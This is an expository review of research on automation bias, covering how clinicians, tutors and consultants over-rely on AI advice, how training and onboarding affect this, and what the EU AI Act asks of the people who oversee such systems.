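In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) object that designers turn to training because they assume operators who miss things have become complacent. Much of their argument draws on breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and a clinician decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. They found that the software could make clinicians miss cancers even when the clinicians said they distrusted it.

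False marks are one reason clinicians miss cancers when using the software. A clinician has to look at each mark and decide why it is there. If they have a minute for each patient and spend four seconds on each of four false marks, they lose more than a quarter of their time and may not finish searching the rest of the image. They may also dismiss a correct mark on a real cancer because obviously false marks surround it. Warning clinicians not to trust the software would not reduce the time lost to false marks, and would make them more likely to dismiss correct ones.

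Other misses come from reasoning correctly about a good tool. Suppose that 1% of images show a cancer, and that the software marks 90% of those and half of the healthy ones. The chance of a cancer in an unmarked image is then

(0.01 × 0.1) ÷ (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.2%,

a fifth of the average. A clinician who is short of time has good reason to search unmarked images less thoroughly, but will then tend to miss the cancers that the software missed. More accurate knowledge of the software would encourage this.

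Clinicians may also demand stronger evidence before recalling a patient when the software has marked nothing. A clinic can handle only so many recalls, so if the marks lead to additional ones, clinicians have to recall fewer other patients. They may then miss some borderline cancers they would have caught without the software, even if they find more cancers in total. Alberdi and colleagues point out that such a tool can lower the risk for the average patient but raise it for a particular group. Training clinicians to recall more unmarked cases would help that group only if the clinic could handle the extra recalls.

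People can rely on a tool they don't trust when a case is very uncertain and they have no better guide. Alberdi and colleagues found evidence of this with cancers that were hard to detect. They also suggest that the mere presence of a tool can reduce people's effort, as the presence of co-workers sometimes does. That would fit the link in Skitka's data between errors and handing over responsibility.

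Training can address some of the causes that Alberdi and colleagues describe. Under the screening procedure, clinicians who had decided on a recall were not supposed to drop it because the software had left the area unmarked. Those who did had misunderstood what the marks were for, which an explanation could correct. The researchers acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that the importance of each cause varies between systems, so a clinic can't use it to work out how many of its misses better training would prevent.

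Procedural rules are not a safe substitute either. A clinic might require clinicians to record a provisional decision before they see the marks, so that they search the whole image first. If they were missing cancers because they had too little time, the extra step would leave them with even less. Software with fewer false marks, or more time for each image, would be more likely to help.

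## Training people to use AI advice

In the AutoCAMS simulation, trainees learn nine faults and the readings that confirm each one. People who ask a language model for advice can't learn such a list, because the model answers questions on almost any subject. Its errors can be hard to spot and predict, and they change when the developer replaces the model. A course therefore has to prepare people for errors the instructor has never seen.

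### Convincing errors in unexpected places

A language model can write as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. This makes its errors harder to distinguish from its correct outputs, which lowers d′, the signal detection measure of how well a user can tell the two apart. A user who rejects 5% of correct outputs will catch 64% of errors if d′ is 2, but only 26% if it is 1.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether written explanations help people judge AI advice. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to decide whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Participants made some decisions alone and others with advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The advice was right in 16 of every 20 cases, including the first five. The table covers the cases where it was wrong.

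| Share of these cases that people judged wrongly | Tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4's verdict only | 66% | 76% |
| Verdict with written reasoning | 75% | 80% |

These cases were hard even without advice, so the wrong advice explains only some of the errors. Written reasoning led people to follow wrong advice more often and reject right advice less often, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. The reasoning made people more willing to accept advice, but no better at telling right advice from wrong. They spent several seconds longer on each case when they had reasoning to read, so they weren't hurrying.

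The tutors resisted wrong advice better than the others, but they also overrode more of the right advice and scored slightly lower overall (71% against 75%). Both groups would have done better by always accepting the advice, which was 80% accurate. The tutors were also much younger on average, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

Users also have trouble predicting where AI will make errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) discusses the "jagged frontier" of AI, meaning that a system can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard. If a colleague solves a hard problem, it is usually safe to trust them with an easier one of the same kind, but this inference is less safe with AI.

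Checking may also take longer. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that a clinician can quickly inspect an area that software has marked on an image, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In the earlier example, a 2-minute check was worthwhile above an error rate of 0.83%. If the check takes 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 8.3%, so a sensible user will skip checks at higher error rates and miss many more errors.

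### When the model changes

Chen and colleagues also gave the same instructions to several OpenAI models and compared the models' verdicts on 216 examples of praise with experts' verdicts. The counts below follow from the accuracy figures they report for a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-4o, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective praise wrongly rejected (of 155) | 7 | 23 |
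| Ineffective praise wrongly approved (of 61) | 18 | 10 |
| All errors | 25 | 33 |

Someone who had worked with the older model would have learned that it approved too often and that its approvals needed checking. Checking every approval would have covered 72% of its errors. The newer model was no more accurate on this task, but most of its errors were rejections, so after a switch the same habit would cover only 30% of them.

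A course can go out of date in the same way while someone is still designing it. The first trial described below of physicians trained to use AI used ChatGPT-4o, and a later one used ChatGPT-5.1. Instructors should therefore label lessons about particular errors with the model version and retest them after an update. A fixed set of cases with known answers, like the 216 examples of praise, makes retesting practical.

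Individual users can't be expected to notice such changes on their own. Sánchez describes a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw alerts for one patient at a time, so they had little basis for estimating either figure.

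### How a short good record misleads

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

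| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience at the task gave some protection against wrong AI suggestions. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced radiologists shifted their ratings towards it significantly more than the two more experienced groups, though the most experienced group had only five people.

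Nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the figures do not show how far accuracy fell below that of unaided reading. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points. Sánchez adds that AI systems in clinical use err far less often than 12 times in 40 and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

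The first ten suggestions, all correct, would have misled a careful statistician too. By the formula used earlier, someone who starts with no view about the error rate should expect about 8% errors after ten correct outputs. The 95% upper bound is 26%, still below the 30% error rate that followed. But every radiologist saw the same ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell how much this affected the results. To find out, researchers would need another group that saw some wrong suggestions among the first ten.

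*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, shows that the radiologists read faster as the experiment went on. They may have been scrutinising the images less, or getting used to the software. Dratsch suggests showing users the system's confidence, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable. Accountability had little effect on checking in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues.

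In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had failed to mark was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it supports the view that missing marks, like wrong ones, can mislead readers.

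In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Human advice can mislead people too, so a course on the flaws of AI may address only part of the problem. Practice in weighing confident second opinions from any source might help as much.

### Physicians who had taken an AI course

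*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol for a trial in Pakistan on how flawed advice affects physicians trained to use AI. The results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically.

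The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For 22 of them, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the 22 with sound recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

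That average understates the effect of the errors, because three of the six recommendations were sound for everyone. If the groups did equally well on those cases, they differed by about 28 points on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only these participants, the difference among them on the three cases with errors was about 40 points.

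However, some of this difference may be a benefit the second group missed rather than harm it suffered. Sound advice could have raised scores above what the physicians would have achieved alone, but the trial can't show whether it did because nobody worked without advice.

The trial also doesn't show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez notes, it had no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial shows only that bad advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation.

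Measuring the course's effect would require a trial of trained and untrained physicians in which half of each group received sound advice and half received flawed advice. Based on the confidence interval in the existing trial, a trial with 22 physicians in each of the four groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the course reduced the loss by at least about 11 or 12 points. Having the same chance of detecting a 7-point reduction would take roughly 240 physicians in total.

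*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial that doesn't isolate the effect of training, because all 60 physicians had received AI training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then worked with a chatbot. Unlike a lecture alone, this kind of practice lets instructors observe what students do with advice.

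### When instruction made results worse

Dell'Acqua and colleagues varied the instruction people received in an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group staff, who had either no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with an overview of how to write prompts. The work circulated in 2023 and was formally published in March 2026, according to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

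In one task, consultants used interviews and financial data to recommend a course of action to a company. One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, by a co-author of the research, explains that the team chose this task because GPT-4 would give a "wrong, but convincing" answer. Without AI, 84% of consultants answered correctly. MIT Sloan reports that the share was 13 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4 and 24 points lower among those who also had the overview.

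The consultants with the overview did worse by about 11 points, but chance could have produced that difference. If half of the 758 consultants did this task and were split equally into three groups, each group had about 126 people, and an 11-point difference would give a p-value of about 0.07. There is stronger evidence that GPT-4 itself lowered performance on the task.

The overview may have made people overconfident by teaching them how to get better answers from GPT-4 without teaching them when to doubt it. It may also have helped them make the wrong answer more persuasive. Both explanations fit the scores. Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI, which could happen with or without an overview.

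The task also wasn't typical, since the researchers had trouble finding one that GPT-4 would fail and consultants would usually solve. Newer models might solve it. On tasks that suited GPT-4, people who used it did better than people who didn't. The result is a reason for employers to teach more than prompt writing, not to withhold instruction.

### Helping users decide which advice to doubt

A course could also make people too suspicious of AI advice. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Radiologists would have lost that gain if they had ignored the AI.

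Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have prompted it poorly or rejected correct suggestions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes an attempt to help physicians doubt AI advice more selectively. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, together with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language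 models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from the effect of the ratings for each case. The ratings seem more useful, since only they show the physician which recommendations to examine. But other models may detect deliberately inserted errors more easily than errors they would have made themselves. If all of the models make the same error, the traffic light will be green even though the recommendation is wrong.

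When people see the AI's advice may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. Instructors could have trainees commit to a provisional answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, then explain any change.

Forming an independent judgment takes skill, and using AI may erode that skill. Sánchez describes 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so different patients or seasonal changes might explain the drop. If AI use did cause it, people who oversee AI will need regular practice working without AI.

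### Choosing examples that show where the model fails

Onboarding means introducing people to a system before they start using it. In the early 2020s, Hussein Mozannar and his colleagues developed a way to choose teaching examples for onboarding. Their approach compares the AI's errors with the errors people would make alone, and looks for examples that would most improve users' decisions about when to rely on the AI.

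Suppose a user relies on an electrocardiogram program for every recording. The program is better than the user overall, but not on the kinds of recording this user has to read.

| Kind of recording | Cases | Program's errors | User's errors alone | Errors avoided by not relying on the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| From an unusual device | 20 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| From a child | 50 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
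| Damaged | 40 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

The first example should be a noisy recording, because that lesson prevents the most errors. The next two should be a recording from the unusual device and the child's recording. The program has its highest error rate (60%) on damaged recordings and those from the unusual device, but a lesson about damaged recordings would prevent no errors, because the user does just as badly on them without the program. An instructor who chose examples by the program's error rate would therefore waste one on damaged recordings.

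The calculation assumes that users generalise correctly. If they see the program fail on one noisy recording and start distrusting it on all recordings, the lesson will do more harm than good. Mozannar and his colleagues modelled how people generalise by assuming that they apply each lesson to cases similar to the example. A later version of the method describes each group of cases in words, so that users don't have to infer what the examples have in common.

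An employer needs cases with known answers and a record of how well people do on them without AI advice. The employer also has to select the cases again when the model changes.

### Telling users about a model's limits

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of introduction with 418 people in the UK. Participants assessed 15 predictions by an AI system that classified skin lesions. For each one, they saw the image, a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. They rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy.

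Before starting, one group saw no example predictions. Other groups saw confident predictions from the AI, unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction.

The examples alone made no reliable difference. The explanation of the AI's weakness brought ratings of individual predictions closer to some measures of its performance but not others, and only in comparison with certain groups. It had no reliable effect on trust in the system as a whole once the researchers accounted for differences between participants. The examples illustrated high and low confidence rather than the cases where relying on the AI would do most harm, so the study did not test Mozannar's approach.

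The researchers also found no evidence that calibration improved with experience. This isn't surprising, because participants never learned which predictions were right. They could notice when the scores conflicted with the map, but had no feedback from which to work out the error rate. The statistical models for calibration over time were also unreliable, so the study provides little evidence about what experience with feedback would do.

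Ventura and colleagues think the cases people saw had more influence than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases. The set accounted for 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings, but about 31% of the variation in how far those ratings were from the AI's actual performance. The second figure is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. If everyone gives a trust rating of 70%, their ratings will be exactly right for a set where the AI is 70% accurate and 10 points off for one where it is 60% accurate. The set would then explain all of the variation in calibration, even though the AI's accuracy had no effect on anyone's trust.

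The study measured participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, but not whether they would follow the advice. The ratings were so closely correlated (0.87 to 0.93) that participants may not have distinguished between the three.

### Showing users more errors

Anthis and colleagues measured a decision with money at stake. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. The tool failed in one, three or five attempts, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants first guessed whether each attempt would succeed and then saw a summary of the results.

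In the second phase, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with instructions they wrote themselves. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this procedure, a person who cares only about average winnings should bid 50 cents times the chance of success.

| Failures in ten demonstrations | Bid if success were as likely as in the demonstrations | Average bid |
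|---|---|---|
| One | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| Three | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| Five | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People who saw more errors bid less, but the difference was small. Low bids could reflect caution or doubts about writing good instructions. But if that had reduced every bid by the same proportion, the group that saw five failures would have bid 15 cents, not 21. People apparently gave the demonstrations less weight than the raw success rates would suggest. That may have been reasonable, since ten attempts are a small sample and many participants probably already had opinions about AI.

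Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to make people less willing to use AI than failures on complex ones would, because they would be more surprising. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, but the difference was not significant. There could still be an effect of about three cents, the same as the effect of going from one failure to three. Participants' expectations of AI's usefulness did fall significantly more after failures on simple diagrams, another case where opinions and behaviour diverged.

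Average bids measure general willingness to use the tool. For onboarding, it matters more whether people bid less on the kind of diagram that had failed and kept bidding on the rest. A course that lowers all bids mainly makes people more suspicious. The AutoCAMS experiments also suggest that lessons from one kind of failure may not carry over to another.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes training and awareness of automation bias part of human oversight. In its original wording, Article 4 requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to do what they can to ensure that their staff have enough "AI literacy", taking account of people's knowledge and the context of use.

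Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover high-risk systems, including some used in recruitment. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output, and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act was amended in 2026, so employers need to check the current wording and when each duty applies.

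Of these duties, awareness of automation bias is the easiest to cover in a short course, but in the flight experiments described earlier, explaining the bias reduced only commission errors, and only among students. Teaching a system's limitations is more promising if the lesson is specific enough for overseers to know which outputs to check. The original articles don't prescribe a number of training hours or a minimum rate of detecting errors. An organisation could therefore document that every overseer had completed a course without knowing whether any of them would catch a wrong recommendation.
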